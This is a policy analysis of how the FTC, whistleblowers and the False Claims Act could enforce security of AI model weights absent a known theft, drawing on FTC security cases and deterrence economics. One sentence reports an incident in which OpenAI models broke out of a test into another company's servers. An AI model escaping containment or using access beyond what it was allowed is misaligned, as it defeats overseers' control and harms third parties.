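The US government has been willing to name those it accuses of copying AI capabilities through distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar complaints, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

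Five months later, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording does not imply that the government ordered the campaigns.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have distilled them later, in which case the agencies' dates are wrong. The discrepancy doesn't refute the broader accusation, which the developers had also made based on their own records.

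Those records make distillation much easier to trace than a theft of weights. Distillation requires sending requests to the model, and these campaigns involved millions of them. The six companies spread their requests across cloud providers and a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations", but every request still had to reach a model that an American company controlled. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to compare records with cloud providers and resellers.

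A hacker can copy the weights without having a customer account or sending the model a request. The copying may show up in the developer's network logs, but only if the developer keeps them long enough and the hacker doesn't erase them. The Equifax hackers erased logs every day.

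## FTC cases brought without a known theft

A false statement about security is unlawful when a company makes it, whether or not anyone breaks in. If a developer told customers that its model weights were protected by controls that did not exist, the FTC could bring a deception case without knowing whether a spy agency had a copy. This is the strongest reply to the claim that undetected theft keeps the FTC from acting against a developer. The FTC has long brought deception cases over security, and according to DFRLab, its earliest security cases all rested on deception.

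### Microsoft's promises about Passport

Passport, which Microsoft launched in October 1999, let people sign in to many websites with one name and password. An add-on called Passport Wallet stored their card numbers. Microsoft told users that the service "achieves a high level of Web Security" and that "powerful online security technology" protected their accounts. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC read these statements as a promise of reasonable and appropriate measures, and alleged that Microsoft had not taken them. According to the complaint, the company lacked adequate procedures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, look for vulnerabilities, and keep records good enough for a security audit or investigation.

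The complaint mentions no intrusion. According to Neowin's *U.S., Microsoft Settle Privacy Charges*, the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, told reporters he was unaware of any. "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act," he said in the FTC's announcement. A company that cannot detect intruders and keeps poor records may have had intrusions without knowing it. The FTC did not have to find out whether any had occurred, because the missing procedures made the promise false either way.

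The investigation followed a July 2001 complaint from 13 consumer groups led by EPIC. According to Neowin, the groups worried about how much control Passport would give Microsoft over personal information. They could read Microsoft's promises and try the service, but they could hardly have seen how it kept its logs. The FTC probably learned about the logging during its investigation, which took a year, according to eWeek's *Feds Chide Microsofts Passport*. The FTC also found that buying with Passport Wallet was no safer for most people than buying without it, and that Passport recorded which sites each user signed in to without mentioning this in its privacy policy.

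Microsoft settled and came under the 20-year FTC order that Senator Wyden invoked after the 2023 email theft. The order required a security programme and barred Microsoft from misrepresenting the security of Passport and similar services. An independent professional had to certify the programme within a year and then every two years. Microsoft also had to keep documents about its compliance for five years and hand them over on request, including any that might "contradict, qualify, or call into question" that compliance.

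FTC staff soon used the order to investigate a flaw that let any Passport user change the password on somebody else's account, which became public in May 2003. Staff looked into how the flaw had arisen and how Microsoft now reviewed changes to its code. In a letter to the company's lawyer, the FTC (2004) said that the flaw dated from before the order and that Microsoft had already been working on measures that would have removed it. Staff closed the investigation on the assumption that Microsoft's statements were accurate and complete.

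In the same review, staff compared Microsoft's public statements with its answers and rejected several of the statements. One had wrongly implied that some users' financial files were unencrypted, which made the company look worse than it was. An order therefore gives staff a reason to examine a company's internal practices even if nobody has reported a theft, although here they relied heavily on the company's own account.

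### False claims that outsiders caught

In 2014 the FTC settled with Fandango, which sells cinema tickets, and Credit Karma, which shows people their credit scores. Both companies' apps encrypted their connections, but the companies had turned off a check of the server's identity that phone operating systems perform by default. Someone on the same café Wi-Fi as a user could therefore pose as the server and read whatever the app sent.

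Fandango assured customers at checkout that it stored and transmitted their card details securely, but its iPhone app left those details open to interception from March 2009 to February 2013 (FTC, 2014). There were no known breaches of card information through the app, according to JD Supra's *FTC Announces Settlements for Mobile App Security Issues*. A security researcher had tried to warn Fandango, but its customer service system misfiled the message.

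Credit Karma promised "industry-leading security precautions" while its apps exposed Social Security numbers and credit reports. A month after a user warned the company about its iPhone app, it released an Android app with the same flaw. The FTC alleged that basic tests would have caught the problem at either company. The law firm ZwillGen summarised the charge as a failure to take low-cost, widely accepted measures.

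The orders, which the FTC (2014) made final that August, required both companies to run security programmes and undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years. They also banned false claims about privacy or security.

Zoom, the video meeting company, is a more recent example. It advertised end-to-end encryption, which allows only the people in a meeting to decode it, but the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access to meetings. Journalists had asked Zoom about the claim and reported in March 2020 that it was false. The FTC did not need to show that anyone had listened in. Its order, which became final in February 2021, again required a security programme and regular outside assessments.

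DFRLab left the Zoom case out of its analysis of "reasonable" security because it concerned one specific false claim. Specific claims are an advantage for the FTC. If an AI developer says that a second employee must approve every request to access the weights, the agency can check whether that is true without first deciding how much protection against a foreign intelligence service is reasonable.

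### Letters and compulsory questions

The FTC can also look for problems itself. In February 2010 it announced that it had written to almost 100 organisations because files with personal information from their networks were available on peer-to-peer file-sharing services. The recipients ranged from a business with eight employees to corporations with tens of thousands, and included schools and local governments. The FTC urged them to review their security but did not accuse them of breaking the law. It also opened non-public investigations of other companies.

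The FTC did less of the searching than its announcement suggested. Since 2007 it had been in contact with Tiversa, a security company that sold the service of finding such files and later featured in the LabMD case. According to a client alert from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, in July 2009 the FTC formally demanded the names of companies for which Tiversa had found exposed documents covering at least 100 people. Congressional investigators later concluded that the agency had relied almost entirely on Tiversa's list. FTC staff checked internet addresses and ran some searches, but they independently found only one of the files.

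Those files were on a network that anybody could join, yet the FTC still depended on an outside company to find them. Stolen weights in a foreign government's data centre would be much harder to find. The FTC would do better to examine how developers protect the original weights, which it can ask them about under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act.

That section lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices without suspecting any of them of a violation. In 2016 the FTC used this power to ask eight makers of mobile devices how they issued security updates, and nine firms that audit the security of card payments how they did their audits. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. It used the same power in its 2025 inquiry into chatbots and children.

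The FTC's current leadership also seems willing to use its 6(b) authority. The FTC's *Privacy and Security Enforcement* lists a dissent by Andrew Ferguson over the release of early findings from a 6(b) study of surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set prices. Ferguson became chairman days later, and the FTC issued the chatbot orders under his leadership eight months after that.

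The FTC could order the leading AI developers to report how fast data can leave the systems that hold their model weights, how long they keep logs, and which parts of their networks they do not monitor. If the answers contradicted a developer's public claims, the FTC could use them to open a case. The FTC normally needs clearance from the White House budget office to send the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are few enough leading developers for it to stay below that number.

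In a 6(b) study, the companies write the answers, and FTC staff do not test the systems. A developer that wrongly believed its monitoring worked would honestly report that it did. The Commission can order a study without suspecting a violation, but it has to vote for the orders and would need some reason to choose this subject over others.

### LabMD and the meaning of "likely" injury

When a company has promised little about security, the FTC has to argue unfairness rather than deception, and show that substantial injury is at least likely. The LabMD case was largely about whether exposing data meets that test when nobody can show that a criminal used it.

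According to *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018), LabMD's billing manager had marked the "My Documents" folder for sharing on LimeWire, a program whose network had between two and five million people logged in at any given time. The exposed file ran to 1,718 pages and included patients' Social Security numbers and codes for their laboratory tests. Tiversa downloaded the file, then falsely told LabMD that others were searching for it and downloading it too. The administrative judge who first heard the case called this Tiversa's "usual sales pitch".

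Tiversa also did not want to receive the FTC's demand for information in its own name, because it was in talks to sell itself. It set up an entity called the Privacy Institute, which received the demand and gave the FTC the file. In May 2015 a Tiversa employee testified that the company had fabricated evidence linking the file to identity thieves. FTC staff then said they would not rely on some of the evidence connected with Tiversa, according to White and Williams' *Administrative Law Judge Rules Against FTC in Data Security Enforcement Action*. A tip about an AI developer could come from a rival or a security vendor with similar reasons to exaggerate.

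The administrative judge dismissed the case in November 2015. WilmerHale's *ALJ Dismisses FTC’s LabMD Complaint* (2015) explains that he wanted proof of probable harm and found that the FTC had shown only possible harm. JD Supra's *ALJ Issues Sweeping Decision Dismissing FTC’s Action Against LabMD* reports that the agency also could not rely on a general risk of a future breach without regard to how probable it was.

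In July 2016 the commissioners reversed him. They held that disclosing the medical file was itself a privacy harm, and that exposing it to millions of LimeWire users was likely to cause substantial injury even if none of them was known to have opened it. They also reasoned that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is very large, even if its probability is low.

That last argument would suit model weights well, because the worst uses of a stolen leading model would be extremely harmful and nobody can reliably estimate their probability. But when the Eleventh Circuit appeals court suspended the order that November, pending its decision, it wrote that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. A year later, WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* still cited the passage as a warning to the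 agency.

The court's final decision in 2018 left the matter open, because it assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair and ruled only on the order's vague wording. Tjoflat illustrated the problem with an imaginary hearing in which the FTC's expert says that a reasonable programme needs some measure, x, and LabMD's expert says it doesn't. Because x isn't in the order, the judge has no way to choose between them. Most of the faulty wording was almost identical to that of Microsoft's 2002 Passport order, which no court had examined because Microsoft had agreed to it.

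Tjoflat also suggested that the FTC might have won if its complaint had alleged only the installation of LimeWire. In that case, he wrote, "a narrowly drawn and easily enforceable order might have followed." This part of the ruling should pose little difficulty for the FTC in a case about weights, since an order could require a specific control, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data.

The LabMD court also said that an unfair practice must offend a well-established policy found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. It pointed to negligence law, which protects patients' privacy against careless invasion. An AI developer's carelessness with its own trade secret fits that law less easily, because courts are often reluctant to hold the victim of a theft responsible for what the thief does next.

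The dispute lasted about nine years from the delivery of the file to the ruling, and LabMD had stopped operating by the time it won.

### D-Link and the lack of a victim

In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link Systems, which sells routers and home cameras, for promoting its products as secure when they had well-known flaws. socalTECH's *D-Link Systems Settles With FTC* (2019) lists default logins with "guest" as both username and password, another flaw that could let an attacker run commands on a router, and an app that handled login details in plain text. The Cause of Action Institute, whose lawyers defended D-Link, objected that the FTC had not identified any breach and had relied on press reports.

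That September, Judge James Donato, of the federal district court in San Francisco, let three of the five deception claims proceed and dismissed the other two along with the unfairness claim. JD Supra reports that the unfairness claim failed because the FTC had not identified a "single incident" in which anyone had accessed, exposed or misused a consumer's sensitive data. Alleging that D-Link had put customers at risk was not enough. The three surviving deception claims concerned the same products but did not require such an incident.

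The ruling made deception cases harder to plead. Donato held that deception claims resemble fraud, so the FTC must give specific details in its complaint, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2017). In the two deception claims that failed, the FTC did not properly identify the misleading statements or say when D-Link had made them. A regulator that wants to sue an AI developer should therefore save dated copies of the developer's security pages.

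Donato allowed the FTC to amend its complaint and hinted that it could claim an injury to customers who bought a device less secure than advertised, because they had arguably lost part of what they paid for. The law firm Hogan Lovells saw this as a possible way to rescue the unfairness claim. This argument would help much less with model weights, because a chatbot gives its subscribers the same answers however well the developer guards the weights. A business that had paid to have a model trained on its confidential records would have a better argument, since a thief who took that model might extract some of the records.

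D-Link settled in July 2019 without any finding of liability. According to the National Law Review, it agreed to run a software security programme and have an outside assessor audit the programme every two years for ten years. The FTC approved the settlement 5–0. Donato's ruling does not bind other judges, and neither it nor the LabMD decision says that unfairness always requires proof of a theft, but an FTC lawyer without a known theft would much rather plead deception.

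### What an AI developer has promised

The deception cases all began with a promise that the company did not keep. A careful AI developer can avoid making such a promise, as Anthropic does when it calls determined state attackers "out of scope". But Anthropic has also made narrower claims that the FTC could check, such as the controls listed in its February 2026 risk report. Because these claims are specific, they are easier to disprove than Microsoft's "high level of Web Security", and easier to plead with the detail that Donato demanded. A developer that publishes nothing specific therefore runs less risk of a deception case than one that explains its controls, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants developers to be open.

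State law limits how little a developer can say about its security. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights, and forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they follow it. The FTC can compare the framework with a developer's actual practice. But the developer can still write it in general terms, and if the developer lied, California's attorney general would have a more direct claim than the FTC.

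The FTC would also have to show that the claim was material to consumers. Passport's users were deciding where to put their card numbers, so a promise of security mattered to them. Many people who choose a chatbot, however, have never heard of model weights. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a developer could answer that it wrote its risk report for researchers and governments and that hardly any customers read it. The agency's case would be stronger if the same claim appeared in sales material for businesses, which often ask about a supplier's security before signing a contract.

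### Who could check the promise

Anyone could download Fandango's app, buy a D-Link router or log in to LimeWire, so a capable researcher could find the flaw without the company's help. Researchers can study an AI developer's website and public models in the same way, but no lawful test from outside will show how quickly someone could copy the weights or whether the logs would record the copying. A researcher who broke into the internal network to find out could face criminal charges. According to Anthropic, even the security reviewers who rated it in late 2026 had no access to its internal systems.

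Passport is therefore a better precedent for AI than the app and router cases. Its failures were internal, and the FTC could establish them because it already had an investigation open. The agency has also faulted internal controls similar to those that protect model weights. DFRLab lists four complaints, against SkyMed, EPN, Chegg and Blackbaud, in which the FTC criticised a company for failing to monitor attempts to move data out of its network. All four concerned consumer data, but monitoring for the theft of weights involves much the same engineering.

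AI developers attract many complaints about privacy, children and false answers, and an investigation that began with one of those could extend to security, as the Passport investigation probably did. FTC staff would still have to ask specifically about the weights and know which of the company's answers to doubt. Without an existing order or a well-chosen set of 6(b) questions, they would most likely learn this from someone who works inside the company.

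## Employees and contractors as the source of a case

An engineer who runs an AI developer's network can know that nobody records the traffic leaving a training cluster, even if no intruder has ever exploited the gap. Outside researchers cannot lawfully test for it, and FTC staff would not know to ask about it. If the developer's sales material promises constant monitoring, the engineer may also know that the promise is false. An insider could therefore give the FTC the basis for a deception case before any theft, or after one that nobody noticed.

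### What an insider can and cannot report

Weak controls are the easiest to report, because the evidence is already in the company's files as risk assessments, rejected budget requests and engineers' warnings. But weak controls alone may not break the law, since the FTC has never said how much protection model weights need. A false statement about security makes a better case, but someone can spot it only if they know both how the controls work and what the company has promised. In a large company, those are often different people. Only a few managers may know about an incident the company has concealed.

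No employee can report a theft that the whole company missed. If an engineer told the FTC that logs were missing, the agency could act on that, but it still would not know whether a foreign government had the weights.

Peiter Zatko's complaint about Twitter shows how much an insider can report without a new breach. Zatko was Twitter's head of security until January 2022, and that July he sent the complaint to the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with its 2011 FTC order, that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software, and that the Indian government had forced the company to hire one of its agents. Twitter called the complaint a false narrative. A proven violation of the order could have led to civil penalties, but the FTC has announced no case based on Zatko's allegations.

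### Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the company's security. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described that security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said the colleagues and leaders who first read the memo mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and Aschenbrenner sent the memo to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed management about security. Management was unhappy, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

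Aschenbrenner did not name the incident in the interview. The *New York Times* identified it as the 2023 hack of OpenAI's messaging system.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company's main charge was leaking a document of ideas about safety and security, which Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing what seemed sensitive. When Aschenbrenner asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) repeats a different version from the news site The Information, in which the alleged leak was to journalists.

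The accounts conflict more sharply over the memo. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that the earlier warning over the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois denied this, saying that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *Times* report. No public document settles the question. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed, but it comes from one party to a bitter dismissal, and employers seldom explain their side fully.

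The memo was the kind of evidence an FTC investigator would want, because it described weak protection of weights and did not depend on a theft. But it went to colleagues, managers and directors, and the public learned of it only in 2024. Even with a copy in 2023, the FTC would have needed either a public claim by OpenAI that the memo contradicted or a theory of how the weak security was likely to injure consumers.

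Speaking out could also be expensive. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars for signing an exit agreement, and that he had refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws helped little, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

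### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The dispute did not concern the security of model weights.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's servers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said the stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my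 job." Wang said the company's reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email, using access that OpenAI had granted for recruiting and that Wang had asked IT to remove. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They also feared that the dismissals were discouraging other employees from speaking up.

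OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

In both disputes, OpenAI said the employees had mishandled information. A developer that wants to keep its weights from spies has good reason to be strict about such conduct, since a foreign government may recruit an employee. RAND's security levels include an insider-threat programme from SL3 upwards. Such a programme is meant to detect staff who gather sensitive documents and send them outside the company. A whistleblower may do the same, so a stricter programme can make it riskier for employees to report that the weights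 are poorly protected from spies.

### Which reports the law protects

Several laws would protect an insider who told a government agency about poor security at an AI developer, but they cover different people and different kinds of reports. California's law matters most in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
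| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | None |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and some independent contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | None |
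| Illinois's general whistleblower law | Employees | Much the same as in New York | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees, and contractors in the 2026 version | A security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a serious danger the company has not dealt with | None |
| SEC whistleblower programme | Employees who report to the SEC in writing | A suspected violation of securities law | 10–30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million |
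| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | False claims for government money | Usually 15–30% of the money recovered |

SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has violated the law. A large developer violates it by failing to follow its published security framework. An engineer on the security team who found that the company was ignoring the framework could therefore tell California's attorney general or a federal authority such as the FTC. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, but that threshold applies only to reports about danger.

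A researcher like Aschenbrenner, whose job was not to secure the weights, might not count as a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would help if the researcher reasonably believed the company was breaking a statute, for example by deceiving customers in violation of Section 5. But it would not clearly protect someone who reported only that security was too weak to stop a state from stealing the weights.

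SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports and to share those reports with their directors at least once a quarter. In 2023 Aschenbrenner got a warning for taking security concerns to the board. Under SB 53, similar concerns could reach the board routinely if a covered employee reported them through the channel.

SB 53's protections do not cover contractors. This is a significant gap because developers rely on cloud providers, data centre staff and hired security testers, any of whom might be the first to notice a missing control.

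The federal bill would fit the theft of weights best. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and it expressly covers lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. An employee would not have to show that the lapse was illegal or that anyone had exploited it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

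In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The whistleblower protections were still not law in mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by then the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

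### Whether the FTC can pay or protect informants

The FTC accepts tips from insiders and can generally keep their names confidential, but it has no programme for paying them. The FTC Act does not forbid a company to punish an employee who talks to the agency, so employees have to rely on other laws for protection. One of these, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects people from liability under trade secret law if they confidentially give a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer could use this exception to explain to FTC staff how a developer's defences work, but it does not prevent the developer from dismissing the engineer.

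In 2004, at the request of Congress, the FTC reported on offering rewards to people who helped it catch spammers. It concluded that insiders were the most likely to have valuable evidence, and that it might take a reward of $100,000 to $250,000 to persuade them to take the risk. Congress never set up the scheme. A 2021 House bill, the FTC Whistleblower Act, would have protected people who reported to the agency, but it did not pass.

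The SEC has had a whistleblower reward programme since 2010 and has paid out more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person in 2023. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. An SEC rule also forbids companies to stop people from contacting the agency, and in 2023 the SEC used it to fine a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, over its exit agreements. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the same rule.

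An insider at an AI developer could use the SEC's whistleblower programme if the company had misled investors about its security, but might well receive nothing. Of the four companies that settled with the SEC over their disclosures after the SolarWinds hack, only Unisys paid more than the $1 million threshold for an award. An informant in the Unisys case could have received between $400,000 and $1.2 million.

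Copying the SEC's percentages would work badly at the FTC, which usually collects no penalty for a first violation. A whistleblower in the Illuminate case would have received nothing because there were no proceeds to share. Twitter's $150 million penalty for violating an earlier FTC order would have produced a reward of $15 million to $45 million. For first violations, Congress would have to fund fixed rewards of the kind the FTC described in 2004.

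### The False Claims Act as a working model

The False Claims Act already lets insiders start security cases and pays them for it. Congress passed it in 1863 to target suppliers who cheated the Union army. It applies when someone knowingly makes a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth.

Under the False Claims Act, a private person, called a relator, can sue on the government's behalf. The case stays secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The relator usually gets 15–25% of any money recovered, or 25–30% if the department declined the case. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2021 the department announced that it would use the Act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

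Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, sued the university in 2022. The government joined the suit and alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon had run without antivirus software until December 2021. It also alleged that Georgia Tech had given the Pentagon a security score of 98 out of 110 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The university replied that the research carried no such security restrictions and that no data had leaked. Its research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025 without admitting liability, and Craig and Koza received $201,250.

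Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle a case brought by Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, who received $1.9 million. The government alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software, did not properly staff or fund its product security, and falsely said that the software met recognised security standards. It maintained that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Illumina denied the allegations.

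Neither case required a known theft or depended on the government noticing the problem first. The relators had worked where the weaknesses were and had a financial reason to report them. These cases are slow, however, and Georgia Tech's took about three years from filing to settlement. The reward system also faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that relators exercise government power without a proper appointment, although other courts had upheld the system for decades.

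### When an AI developer sells to the government

In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An insider could sue an AI developer under the False Claims Act if the company had been paid under a government contract and had knowingly misrepresented its security in a way that mattered to the government's decision to pay.

The outcome would depend largely on the wording of the contract. According to the government, Georgia Tech's contracts required it to protect defence information. Similar clauses would cover an agency's files on a developer's servers, but usually not the weights of a commercial model. A developer that hosts a model for the government may also have to meet federal standards for cloud services. An insider could sue if the developer lied about monitoring the part of its network that hosts the model, and monitoring that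 part would also help protect the copy of the weights stored there. The developer probably keeps other copies in training clusters that the standards don't cover.

Illumina is a closer precedent, because its alleged false claims concerned the product it sold. A developer that told an agency its weights were secure against state hackers, while its engineers knew otherwise, might face a similar case. But in 2016 the Supreme Court held that a misrepresentation must be material to the government's decision to pay, and that if the government pays despite knowing the truth, this is strong evidence that the misrepresentation was not material. Anthropic has publicly said it does not claim to stop determined state attackers, so an agency that buys from Anthropic anyway would struggle to argue later that it had expected such protection.

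The amount at stake also depends on the contract's price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, and triple damages on a $1 loss would be $3. The penalties of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim would still apply, but a contract with one invoice might produce only one penalty. An insider would have a much better case under a large contract that expressly required the developer to protect its weights, for example by capping outgoing data or having a second employee approve access. The developer would then risk a lawsuit from any engineer who knew it had not met that requirement.

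## What a rarely imposed penalty does to incentives

A penalty for poor security is useful mainly for what it leads companies to do before a theft. Its effect depends on its size and on how likely a company is to pay it. When model weights are stolen, the company pays only if several uncertain steps all happen.

### How the links multiply

The usual starting point is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money differently. The essay covers white-collar offences as well as robbery and murder, and its logic extends easily to a company deciding how much to spend on security. A company that cares only about the average outcome treats a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability as a certain cost of $10,000, as Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident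 Law*.

For a theft of weights, the chance of paying is:

noticed × disclosed × investigated × found liable

Each term is the probability of that step if the earlier ones have happened, and "found liable" here includes having to pay.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a set of controls costs $200 million and cuts the chance that a state steals the weights from 30% to 10%. If a theft has a 30% chance of being noticed and each of the three later steps has a 50% chance, 3.75% of thefts lead to a penalty (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The controls lower the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points, which saves the developer an average of 0.75% of the penalty (0.2 × 0.0375). They pay for themselves only if the penalty is at least $200 million ÷ 0.0075, or about $26.7 billion. If every theft led to a penalty, a $1 billion penalty would be enough.

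| Assumption | Chance of a penalty after a theft | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four links as above | 3.75% | $26.7 billion |
| Companies disclose every theft they notice | 7.5% | $13.3 billion |
| Somebody notices every theft | 12.5% | $8 billion |
| Somebody notices every theft, and companies disclose them all | 25% | $4 billion |
| Every theft leads to a penalty | 100% | $1 billion |

The example assumes that the FTC is equally likely to win whether or not the developer has the controls. In practice the FTC asks whether security was reasonable, so a developer that bought the controls might escape liability altogether. If it did, the controls would be worth more to the developer, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $17.8 billion.

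Real penalties are much smaller. Twitter paid $150 million, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, by far the FTC's largest privacy penalty up to then. Given the links above, even a threatened $5 billion penalty would justify spending only $37.5 million on the controls.

These sums also overstate the threat to most AI developers, because a first violation normally carries no fine and the AMG Capital ruling limits what the FTC can recover for consumers. Lawyers, bad publicity and outside assessments also cost money, but those costs would have to run into the billions to change the result.

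### Whether larger fines could make up for rare ones

An obvious remedy in Becker's model is to raise the fine. If companies care only about the average penalty, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine deters them equally well. It also costs less to enforce, because investigators and courts cost money, whereas a fine moves money from the offender to the state. The cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

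The FTC could not easily do the same over stolen weights. A single year-long lapse costs a company at most about $19 million, so it would take nearly 1,400 of them to reach $26.7 billion. The agency can try to count violations by the number of consumers a company misled, which gives much larger totals, but generally only if the company has broken an earlier order. A court might also be reluctant to ruin a company that was itself the victim of a crime. FTC cases often take three or four years, so the executives who rejected the controls may have left before the company pays.

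Companies may consider risk as well as the average loss. As Shavell notes, a 10% chance of losing $100,000 deters a cautious party more than a certain loss of $10,000, so a cautious developer would buy the controls at a lower penalty than the example suggests. People who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker cites work by Smigel (1965) and Ehrlich (1967) that usually found this pattern in data on seven serious crimes. Which description fits an AI developer is hard to say, but its investors can lose no more than they put in and their possible gains are very large, which is a reason to expect some willingness to take risks.

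### Shavell's four conditions

If penalties after a theft deter so weakly, the government could instead set security rules beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

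A company usually knows its own business better than a regulator does, which favours liability. An AI developer knows where it keeps its weights, which controls would slow down its researchers, and which warnings it has ignored. Intelligence agencies, however, may know much more than the developer about the attackers. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator can't tell companies apart, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. The few leading AI developers hold similar assets and face the same attackers, so a single standard would fit them better than it would fit, for example, all businesses that keep customer records. Overall, these differences in knowledge favour liability only slightly.

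A company's ability to pay matters because it can't lose more than it owns. If a theft could do $500 billion of harm and the developer has $100 billion, the developer will act as if the harm were $100 billion at most. For stolen weights, the legal limits on FTC penalties would usually cap what the developer pays at well below the amount that would bankrupt it.

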